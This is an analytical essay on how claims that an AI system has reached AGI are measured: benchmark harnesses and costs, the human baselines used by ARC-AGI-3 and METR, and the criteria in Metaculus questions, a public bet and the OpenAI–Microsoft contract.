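Pooling can also happen under a single model's name. In its July post, OpenAI contrasted Sol's poor ARC-AGI-3 score with its wins in other games. Sol beat Pokémon FireRed in a harness that gave it only images, and it played Slay the Spire by controlling a computer through Codex. Because Sol had different help in each game, the wins don't show what it could do in any one set-up.

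In a milder case, Live Science reports results from two different runs of Astra side by side. The 99.9% score came from the run at high effort. The finding that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels came from the run at maximum effort, which scored 98.6%. The difference hardly matters here, but readers know that only because ARC Prize published both runs.

### What to report with a score

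A score is much easier to interpret if it comes with the harness, the cost and any human help. For Astra's best result, a full report would look something like this:

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the 55 semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 in a single run at high reasoning effort with OpenAI's provider adapter. It had no web search or code execution, and nobody guided its play. The run cost $18,817.

The cost belongs there because money can buy more attempts, more agents and longer reasoning. Astra's run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. ARC Prize's policy limits a run to $10,000, but each of the twelve Astra runs in the table cost more than $17,000. If ARC Prize had stopped them at the limit, the scores might have been lower.

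Human help is harder to summarize in one line because it can come at any stage. A person may choose the problem, suggest an approach, reject failed attempts or decide when the work is finished. For a major result such as a proof, developers could publish the full record of their exchanges with the system, including unsuccessful runs, so that readers can see which ideas came from the person.

Published scores also need a record of changes. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for Astra and found that five figures had changed. Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78%. Companies often correct mistakes, and the changes alone are not evidence of bad faith. But readers need to know whether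 a score changed because of a corrected typo, a new run or a different harness, so each change should come with a date and a reason.

With these details, readers could immediately spot a comparison like 99.9% against 7.8%. They might still disagree about whether retained reasoning counts as part of the system, but each could look up the score for the system they had in mind.

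## Which humans are the comparison

GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 compares it with people, so the score's meaning depends on who those people were, how the testers chose them, and what training, tools, time and pay they had. Companies' definitions of AGI don't specify any of this. Fletcher and Khan point out that the definitions from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could refer to the best human at each task, a randomly selected human or an average of all humanity. Some discussions imply a comparison with many people at once.

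### The groups in use

Whether a system counts as human-level can depend on which people it is compared with. Most adults can't read chest X-rays, so a system that reads them moderately well is far better than the median adult but may still be worse than nearly every radiologist.

Some tests compare AI with the general public, and others compare it with experts. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) describes these people as knowing the field but not the particular task. The table compares METR's group with the others.

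| Scheme | People | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Differ from test to test |
| Burnell and colleagues | A representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education | The same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI |
| *ARC-AGI-3* | Members of the public in San Francisco | No instructions, one attempt, 20 to 30 minutes per game |
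| Kwa and colleagues | Skilled people, mainly in software | Timed work, mostly on tasks of eight hours or less |
| GDPval | Experienced professionals in 44 occupations | Tasks from their own line of work |

Burnell and colleagues set a minimum level of education because real work often requires knowledge that people learn at school. They considered a stricter standard, matching the best person in the sample on every faculty, but they note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. A maximum also depends on sample size. The best of 10,000 people will usually beat the best of 100, so testers could raise the standard just by recruiting more people.

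GDPval's human baseline comes from experienced professionals in 44 occupations, and nobody is experienced in all of them. A system that matched these experts on every task would have done something no individual can do.

Readers of published results often cannot tell what standard a system has met. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei et al., 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from AI evaluations against a checklist. It concluded that the usual methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support firm comparisons between people and models, although developers often claim "superhuman" results.

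### From players' actions to a score

ARC Prize documents its baseline unusually well, so it is possible to see how much depends on it. For each level that a model completes, the score is

level score = (human actions / AI actions)².

ARC Prize squares the ratio of baseline actions to the model's actions so that blind trial and error earns little. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% instead of 50%. To save money, ARC Prize also stops a model that exceeds five times the baseline on a level, so the lowest score for a completed level in its own runs is 4%.

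Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the last carries 6/21 of the weight, or 29%, and the first carries less than 5%. A model that completes only the first five can score at most 71% on that game, however efficiently it plays. A model that beats the human baseline on a level earns a small bonus, which can make up for a poor score on another level of the same game, but its score for the game can't exceed 100%.

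The human baseline in this formula changed soon after the launch. In March 2026 it was the second-best result among ten first-time players, The Decoder reported. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on April 14 it became the median player's result on each level, and that the cap on a level rose from 1.0 to 1.15 times the baseline. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to finish in the fewest possible actions, so a baseline set by one very fast player lowered other players' scores for bad luck. Under the old cap, a player could also beat the baseline easily on every level but one and still score below 100%.

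Suppose the second-best player needed 10 actions on a level and the median player needed 14. The same play by an AI would get quite different scores depending on which of the two it is compared with.

| AI's actions | Score against a baseline of 10 | Score against a baseline of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 51% | 100% |
| 20 | 25% | 49% |
| 40 | 6% | 12% |

ARC Prize put the net effect of its changes at about half a percentage point for both people and AI. The leading models were scoring below 1% at the time, so nearly doubling their scores added very little. The same change of baseline could add 20 points or more to the score of a model in the middle of the range.

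The new baseline can't fully explain why the launch scores differ from those in the April paper. Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% in The Decoder's launch report to 0.50% in *ARC-AGI-3*, while GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. The new rules can only raise the score for a given piece of play, so something else must have changed for GPT-5.4, perhaps the run or the reasoning effort. All the scores from May onwards, starting with GPT-5.5's 0.43%, came after the new baseline.

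### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize's formula takes the median of only the players who completed the level. When their number is even, ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two, so if four people complete a level, the third-fastest sets the baseline.

Leaving out testers who failed makes the baseline stricter on harder levels. All ten testers completed the public game r11l, so the sixth-fastest person sets the standard on its last level. Only two of 14 completed bp35, so the slower of the two sets the standard on its last level. The April change in the baseline from the second-best player to the median player made no difference on that level. Astra beat the median on nearly every level, so on the difficult ones it beat people who had already outperformed most other testers.

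ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games also describes the group, not any individual. It means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed it. For the 25 public games, ARC Prize reports 342 attempts, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. Different people solved different games, and nobody is known to have solved them all. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports 2,893 attempts by 486 people, an average of about six games each.

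A typical tester would therefore score far below 100% on ARC Prize's scale. In the six-level game sp80, two of the 12 players finished, and the median player completed two levels, which earns at most 14% for the game under the scoring formula.

Some of the people who failed might have succeeded with more time or a better reason to persist. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, well short of the limit, and a player who gave up lost only the $5 bonus for completing a game. ARC Prize excluded people who rushed through the games with little effort, but it couldn't know how hard the others tried. A larger bonus might have raised the share of games people solved, even if their ability stayed the same.

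On LessWrong, momom2 adds that the human baseline may be close to the fewest possible actions in one game and far from it in another. Two models with the same score could then differ a good deal in how close they came to perfect play.

The leading models of March 2026 still did worse than ordinary people. They scored below 1% on the semi-private set, while people who had never seen the games finished about four in ten of the public ones. But a typical person would not have scored 100%, so comparing the models with that figure overstates the gap.

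Other game tests use different human baselines. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results it describes as human-level on ARC-AGI-3 and two of these tests, MazeBench and DiG-bench. The MazeBench baseline is the median of the top 50 human players, so a model that matched it would be far better than an ordinary player. DiG-bench is a set of text games with hidden rules, and its designers report that at least one person solved each game on a first attempt. A model that won 20 of its 21 public games would fall short of what humans collectively achieved, but it might still beat every individual who tried.

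With the Schema harness, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on ARC-AGI-3's public games and used only 57% of the human action total across their 183 levels. Because the score is capped, ARC-AGI-3 can show that a model has reached the baseline but hardly shows how far the model exceeds it.

### METR's time horizon

METR uses human working time to measure the difficulty of a task, rather than comparing a model's score with a person's. A model's time horizon is the time skilled people take to complete tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate. It does not measure how long the model works, which may be a few minutes.

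METR pays people to do the tasks and times them, then gives the same tasks to the model. It fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here t is the time people need for a task, h is the model's horizon, and β is how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. If β is 0.7, a model with an eight-hour horizon at 50% reliability has a horizon of about two hours at 80%. An employer might want 99% reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring this would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

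Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours and covering 148 of about 170 tasks. The people were new to each task. Someone who maintained the software every day would usually finish sooner, so a model's horizon measured against that person's time would be shorter, even if the model did the same work.

The skilled people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, or 51%. METR calculates its human time by averaging only the successful attempts. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that human reliability, like a model's, tends to fall as tasks get longer, so an AI may never reach a 50% success rate at every task length. A model with the same record as METR's people on these tasks would have a limited horizon, which a reader could mistake for evidence that the model falls short of humans.

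Researchers disagree about how to correct for such problems, and some of the main corrections raise models' time horizons while others lower them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. In March 2026, METR estimated that correcting for noise in the human times could lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

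Differences between people matter even more. ErnestScribbler finds that an error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the people METR timed an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers" and thinks we can learn almost nothing of substance from the measure. That overstates the problem, because the growth rate is much more reliable than the horizons. If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. In every variation ErnestScribbler tried, the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

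If METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, those people would have finished them faster than the people who did the easy tasks would have. The harder tasks would then look too short, newer models' horizons would be too low, and true progress would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for machines. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending an AI system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

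### METR's results of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reported that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

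The same progress makes models harder to measure. To find where a model's success falls to half, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how estimates become less certain when those tasks run short. In February, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, but with a range from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

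The new set also includes tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its employees considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff set the standard for the evaluation-design task, and most software engineers might not have met it either.

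OpenAI's internal figures look much lower than METR's. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October, agents completed 46% of such tasks without human help, and 35% of those estimated to take four to eight hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, compared with METR's 27 hours. The two results are compatible because METR's tasks are self-contained and checkable, while OpenAI's come from its researchers' daily work. The human comparison also differs. OpenAI estimates hours for research done inside the company, probably by people who know its systems, while METR times people who are new to the task and may get far less done in an hour.

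### Long tasks and few people

METR can fairly easily hire somebody for an afternoon. Getting people to attempt a three-week task is harder, because few skilled people will leave their jobs to do it, each attempt costs thousands of dollars, and about half of the attempts may fail. Testers increasingly estimate how long humans would take instead of measuring it. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, 31 of them were at least eight hours long, and METR had measured human times for only five of those.

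METR's work on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible shows how rough such estimates can be. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR wanted to know what human improvements to the training method had cost. It interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind each improvement, so part of the human baseline for judging AI models came from an AI model. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work, valued at $150 an hour, for each 1% gain in speed. METR itself calls the result very uncertain.

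### People who work with AI

Even a tester with unlimited money would now have trouble finding the right people, because so many of them work with AI. AI's effect on their performance has changed quickly. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI tools from early 2025, although they had expected to be faster. In November 2026, Newsroom America mentioned a heavily redacted METR study which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

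Such people are hard to time. METR (2026) notes in its February progress report that developers now run several AI agents at once, so it is no longer clear how long any one task took. METR's *Notas de investigación*, a page of research notes, describes a trial from late November that took a different approach. People had eight hours to make a training program run faster and were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. A trial like this can show how much a better model helps people, but it doesn't include unaided humans for comparison because both groups use AI.

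People who are supposed to work alone may use AI anyway. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) used keystrokes and text to estimate that 33% to 46% of a group of online workers paid to summarise research abstracts had used a language model. Language models summarise well, so the share may have been lower for other tasks, but the models have become far better and more widely used since 2023. A "human" score from an unsupervised online panel may now largely reflect ChatGPT's performance. ARC Prize avoided this by testing people in person, which is one reason its baseline is expensive to repeat.

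Reliance on AI may also weaken people's own skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres or in their patients may explain some of the drop. If the effect is real and widespread, a model could come to outperform the average doctor without improving, because the doctors' skills had declined.

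### Whether to freeze the comparison

Testers could fix the baseline at unaided people, which would let readers compare a score from 2026 with one from 2030. Horsepower is a similarly fixed standard. James Watt set the unit in the eighteenth century, and engineers still use it without adjusting it for stronger breeds of horse.

For AGI, there is a stronger reason to compare the system with people who aren't using it. People who may use the system under test can give it the whole task. Someone who knew when to accept its work unchanged would never do worse than the system, so it could at best match the people it is compared with, even if it outperformed every unaided person at everything. The standard would also rise with each new model. People don't always use AI that well, as METR's 2025 trial showed, but a test of AGI shouldn't depend on how well they use it.

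One argument for letting the baseline move is that the comparison should reflect the choices people face now. An employer in 2026 is usually choosing between an AI system working alone and a worker who uses one, and a system that outperforms unaided people may still do worse than that worker. Testing people without their normal tools is also artificial. But the same-tools rule of Burnell and colleagues has become hard to apply, because an ordinary web search now often returns an answer written by AI.

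Unaided people aren't a fixed standard either, if their skills fade. To keep the comparison completely fixed, testers would have to keep using the results of particular people from a particular year. ARC Prize has made this possible for its public games by releasing step-by-step recordings of all 342 attempts. But developers can train on public games, and testers would have to recruit new players for new ones.

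For a claim of AGI, the unaided comparison seems right, because the claim is that a machine's abilities are as general as a human's, and a person using Astra has Astra's abilities too. For decisions about jobs, the comparison should be with people as they now work. Testers can limit the drift in the unaided group with a method used by examination boards, which put a few old questions into each new exam to check whether this year's candidates are stronger or weaker than last year's. Each new panel of people would do some older tasks that have stayed private, along with the new ones. If the panel did worse than earlier panels on the old tasks, the testers could adjust the new baseline to compensate.

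## How forecasts, bets and contracts decide that AGI has arrived

People who forecast AGI, bet on it or sign contracts that depend on it have to write down in advance what will count as AGI. If they leave the tasks, the training data, the system or the human comparison vague, somebody has to decide later whether the definition has been met, often with money or a reputation at stake. The best-known attempts are two questions on Metaculus, a site where volunteers forecast events. Each has attracted about 1,800 forecasters.

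### Four tests and a limit on exam papers

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020) is the easier question. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, called any system that met the criteria an AGI, but the later title calls it only "weakly general". To qualify, "a single unified software system" must pass four tests, which the early version describes as "all easily completable by a typical college-educated human".

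| Test | Requirement | What outsiders can't easily check |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize" | Whether a different contest is close enough |
| Pronouns | Score "90% or more on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge" | Whether the system had seen the answers |
| School mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT, a US university admission exam, from images of the pages, with "less than ten SAT exams as part of the training data" | How many SAT exams were in the training data |
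| Video game | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and "explore all 24 rooms" after less than 100 hours of play | How much the system had already read about the game |

The Winograd challenge uses sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" refers to.

The list specifies which tasks count, and a strong result on one test can't make up for failing another. But a developer could train a model just for these four tests, and it would qualify even if it could do little else.

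The limit on SAT exams in the training data is the hardest condition to verify. A model trained on much of the internet has probably read more than ten of them, but only its developer could find out. Read literally, the clause may disqualify every leading model, however good it is at mathematics. The clause also allows training on other problems if they are "arguably distinct from SAT exams", so a developer could train a model on a million similar questions and argue that they were distinct enough.

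The 100-hour limit on playing Montezuma's Revenge does not include reading about the game. A model that had read a guide to every room would need to learn much less from the game than a person who had never heard of it.

The human standard is also inconsistent. About three-quarters of SAT takers score below the 75th percentile. College graduates may do better than the average student, but a typical graduate would probably not find that score easy to reach.

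The conversation test refers to a competition that no longer exists. The Loebner Prize reserved its silver medal for a program that judges couldn't tell from a person in a text conversation. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* notes that the last contest, in 2019, had a very different format. It calls the conversation test the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which people try to make the system fail. Metaculus had a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), which it closed in March 2025 with the answer "Ambiguous".

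In February 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick argued that AI had passed every test except the Atari game. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the conversation test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT. The question, however, requires one system to pass every test. A later model might well pass these three, but someone would have to show it, and the limit on SAT exams would still apply.

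Metaculus says a "unified" system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe its progress in a game, and should not be "cobbled together" from specialised parts. This would exclude a chatbot that simply passes the game to a separate Atari program. It is less clear whether a model counts as unified if it writes its own program to play the game or hands the game to a copy of itself running in a different harness.

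Metaculus accepts either a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the developers. In a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide by majority vote. Since only developers know what was in their training data, the three voters might have to decide whether to believe the developers. Brockman's remarks about Astra wouldn't be enough, because he said that AGI had arrived but didn't say that Astra met these criteria.

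### The harder question

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) sets a higher standard. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a copy of the question on a site where people bet play money, preserves an earlier wording. The system again has to be unified and pass four tests:

- It has to pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask questions designed to expose it.
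- Given written instructions and suitable robotic equipment, it has to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent.
- It has to average 90% on a set of multiple-choice questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, with at least 75% in every subject.
- It has to solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one answer per problem.

The model car test requires physical work, which many definitions of AGI leave out. It also makes the system boundary harder to draw, because the robot's fingers could cause a failure. The other tests have the usual problem with training data, because both sets of questions are public and the criteria don't limit how many of them a system may have seen.

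The human standard here is that each test is "completable by at least some humans", which is much looser than requiring that a typical graduate could complete it. The multiple-choice questions include professional law and medicine, so one person might pass that test, another the programming test and a third the model car test, even if nobody could pass them all.

Metaculus has also changed the criteria. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* shows that by March 2026 the test no longer required at least 75% in every subject, only a 90% average. A system that scored 92% on 56 of the 57 subjects and zero on the last would average 90.4%, so it could now pass. People who made forecasts under the old wording were predicting when a system would meet the stricter criteria.

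### How the forecasts moved

Each date in the table is the forecasters' median, the date by which they collectively saw a 50% chance of success.

| When forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
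| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

Between July 2025 and June 2026, the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved later by more than a year, although AI systems improved enormously. Forecasters may have become less optimistic about the technology, or they may have noticed that a question can stay open because nobody has run the tests or disclosed the training data. The medians can't show which explanation is right, and the same doubt applies to the later move in the other direction. When Metaculus published the latest figures, it had not declared either question settled, and the middle half of the forecasts for weakly general AI ran from September 2026 to November 2029.

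Other forecasts depend on the same criteria. Metaculus also asks how long it will take to get from weakly general AI to the first superintelligent AI, and the latest median was 28 months. If Metaculus recognizes weakly general AI late only because nobody has arranged a suitable Turing test, the gap will look shorter than it is.

### Ten tasks and a panel of judges

At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they set out ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him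 a 17% chance.

*On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion on Physics Forums, quotes a breakdown of the tasks by difficulty. Ordinary adults can do four of them, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game. Two more, writing sound legal briefs and producing large programs without bugs, need expert ability. The last four are at the limit of what the best humans can do: writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, making a Nobel-calibre discovery, and translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

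A system could therefore do every task on the list that ordinary adults and experts can do and still score only six, so it would need two of the four hardest tasks to reach eight. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence, and accuses Marcus of shifting the debate to them after helping to write a definition based on a well-educated adult. The objection is fair if the bet is supposed to define AGI. The accusation is weaker, because Marcus agreed to the ten tasks almost a year before that definition came out.

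When OpenAI released Astra, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of earlier forecasts, had judged that AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task. The evidence has since grown stronger for at least two other tasks. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 bear directly on learning new video games, although the games in that test are much simpler than commercial ones. The AGI Society also reports that a stronger internal OpenAI model produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that OpenAI used Astra to formalise it. This is impressive evidence for the proof-translation task, but the bet requires a system that can translate arbitrary proofs.

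The judges will also have to decide whether results from different systems can be combined. The bet refers to "AI systems" in the plural, so Brundage could argue that one model's legal briefs and another's proofs both count. They may have to decide whether a major mathematical proof is a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery, and how much human guidance is allowed. A panel can settle these points sensibly, but Marcus and Brundage could not know how it would rule when they made the bet.

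### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

For years, a declaration of AGI could have changed what Microsoft was entitled to under its agreements with OpenAI. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had agreed in 2023 to define AGI as systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits, the maximum that OpenAI's earliest investors were due to receive.

A profit threshold avoids most of the difficulties of testing. Customers decide which tasks matter by paying for them, nobody has to inspect the training data, and the system being judged includes whatever makes the product sell. But the definition doesn't compare the AI with humans, and profits depend on competition and the price of computing as well as on the AI. A narrow product could pass the threshold, and a very general system might never reach it if rivals had copied it. The reported wording also concerned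 what systems were *capable* of earning, so the two companies could have disagreed about a profit forecast.

In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* adds that revenue sharing would continue until the panel verified AGI, and that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at verification or in 2030, whichever came first.

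OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to resist. The panel was a sensible response to this conflict, but its members would still have needed a definition. The companies said in a joint statement in February 2026, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged.

Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft abandoned the arrangement. OpenAI (2026) presented the amended agreement of April 27 as a way to give both companies more certainty. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and that OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030. Both terms depend on dates, not on whether AGI has arrived. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" in September,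 his words therefore did not affect Microsoft's rights. If OpenAI had formally declared AGI six months earlier, a panel would have had to decide whether the declaration was right.

### How the definition changes the date

In November 2026, Shane Legg provisionally estimated a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028. He uses the term for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do. It would not have to match the achievements of exceptional people or build a model car.

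In *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives this a 25% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2034. His forecast differs from Legg's, but they may still agree about the technology, because 90% of knowledge-work jobs include many that a typical person couldn't do without years of training. Alexander also made his estimate five months earlier, so he may have changed his mind since.

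Alexander forecasts when AI will be able to do the jobs separately from when it will actually do them. He sees a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. Adding his two median estimates puts that level of use around 2044, although medians don't strictly add. An employer who defines AGI by use and an AI developer who defines it by ability could agree with all of his numbers and still give dates a decade apart.

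A survey of AI researchers published in 2024 shows an even larger effect. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites its median forecast of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. The survey is too old to show what researchers expect now, but much of the gap seems to come from how people respond to the two descriptions rather than from a real delay between two events. The labour question was about whether machines *could* do every occupation, not whether employers would use them. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly so.

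| What has to happen | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One system passes four tests, including an Atari game | 50% by September 2027 | Metaculus, second half of 2026 |
| An agent can do what people can typically do cognitively | 65% before 2028 | Legg, November 2026 |
| One system passes four harder tests, including a model car | 50% by November 2030 | Metaculus, second half of 2026 |
| AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 | Astral Codex Ten, June 2026 |
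| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 | Survey published in 2024 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 50% by 2116 | Survey published in 2024 |

Different people gave these dates at different times, so the definitions don't explain all the differences between them. But a headline that gives one of them as "when AGI will arrive" leaves out information that could move the date by decades.

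### Precise tests and trusted judges

A precise criterion makes it easier to agree on whether a system has passed, but the system may pass without being what anyone meant by AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a bet on this possibility. Its creator worried that a rigid model, unable to develop new capabilities for itself, might satisfy the harder Metaculus question. Bettors put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%, but they had traded only 77 units of play money, so this is little more than a few people's opinion. The market's own criterion is also loose, because its creator will decide whether the winning system feels like AGI.

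The opposite error is possible too. A system could do nearly all office work and still fail the Metaculus tests because its training data included eleven SAT exams, more than the rules allow. It might also fail the Turing test because its developer had trained it to say that it is an AI whenever someone asks. Metaculus would be applying its rules correctly, but readers would be wrong to conclude that no system could do nearly all office work.

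Loose criteria avoid these errors only if people trust the judge. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was set to pay out if "industry experts" agreed that it had happened. One bettor refused to take part, arguing that industry experts are biased. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly argues that a criterion is less suitable as a public standard when its supporters profit from it, though their interest doesn't make it false. The paper recommends asking who may adopt, certify and revise a definition.

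Even an honest judge with no money at stake can have trouble deciding whether a prediction she wrote herself has come true. In August 2026, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored predictions that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had made in January. Her numerical forecast of AI's time horizon on software tasks had looked clearly too low by March. She had also predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. She first decided that this prediction was wrong too, but then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

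Forecasters can avoid judging whether a system is AGI by asking whether a company will claim that it is. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI, and the answer was clearly no. The same question about Astra would have been much harder to answer, because Brockman spoke of AGI at the launch without formally declaring it.

The most workable arrangement is probably a list of specific tests, with a panel to decide cases the list doesn't cover. The harder Metaculus question and the Marcus–Brundage bet come close to this. It works best if neither side can choose the judges after seeing the results, and if the judges say beforehand how they would treat likely disputes, such as a system made of several models or a developer that won't disclose its training data. Microsoft and OpenAI had a panel but still preferred a fixed date, which suits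 companies that need to know when a licence ends but doesn't help determine whether AGI has arrived.

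## Which claims a result can support

People have to decide what a new result shows even when they haven't agreed on a test or a judge. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, said on OpenAI's launch page that the model had effectively reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI, which is consistent with Kamradt's statement because a system can match people on one benchmark without matching them in general.

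The table lists claims from weakest to strongest. Someone who argues from a test score to a claim near the bottom needs all the premises above it as well.

| Claim | Extra premise | Open term that most threatens it | Evidence that would supply the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system did this once | The record is accurate and complete | Where the system begins and ends | A log showing the harness, the cost and any human help |
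| It beats a named group on a named benchmark | The people and the system faced comparable conditions, and the result was not luck | Which humans are the comparison | Full human results and repeated runs |
| It would do so on new tasks from the same source | The test items are a fair sample and were new to the system | What the system was trained on | Fresh tasks, drawn at random |
| It matches humans in an ability | The benchmark covers the ability, and nothing narrower explains the scores | Which tasks count, and the training data | Tests that change whatever might explain the scores |
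| It matches humans in general | The tested abilities represent all those that matter | Which tasks count, and the other three terms too | An agreed population of tasks, which nobody has |

### From one success to a comparison with people

A trustworthy record is almost all the evidence needed to claim that a system did something once. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude is about the strongest evidence of this kind, because anyone can rerun the computer check in Lean.

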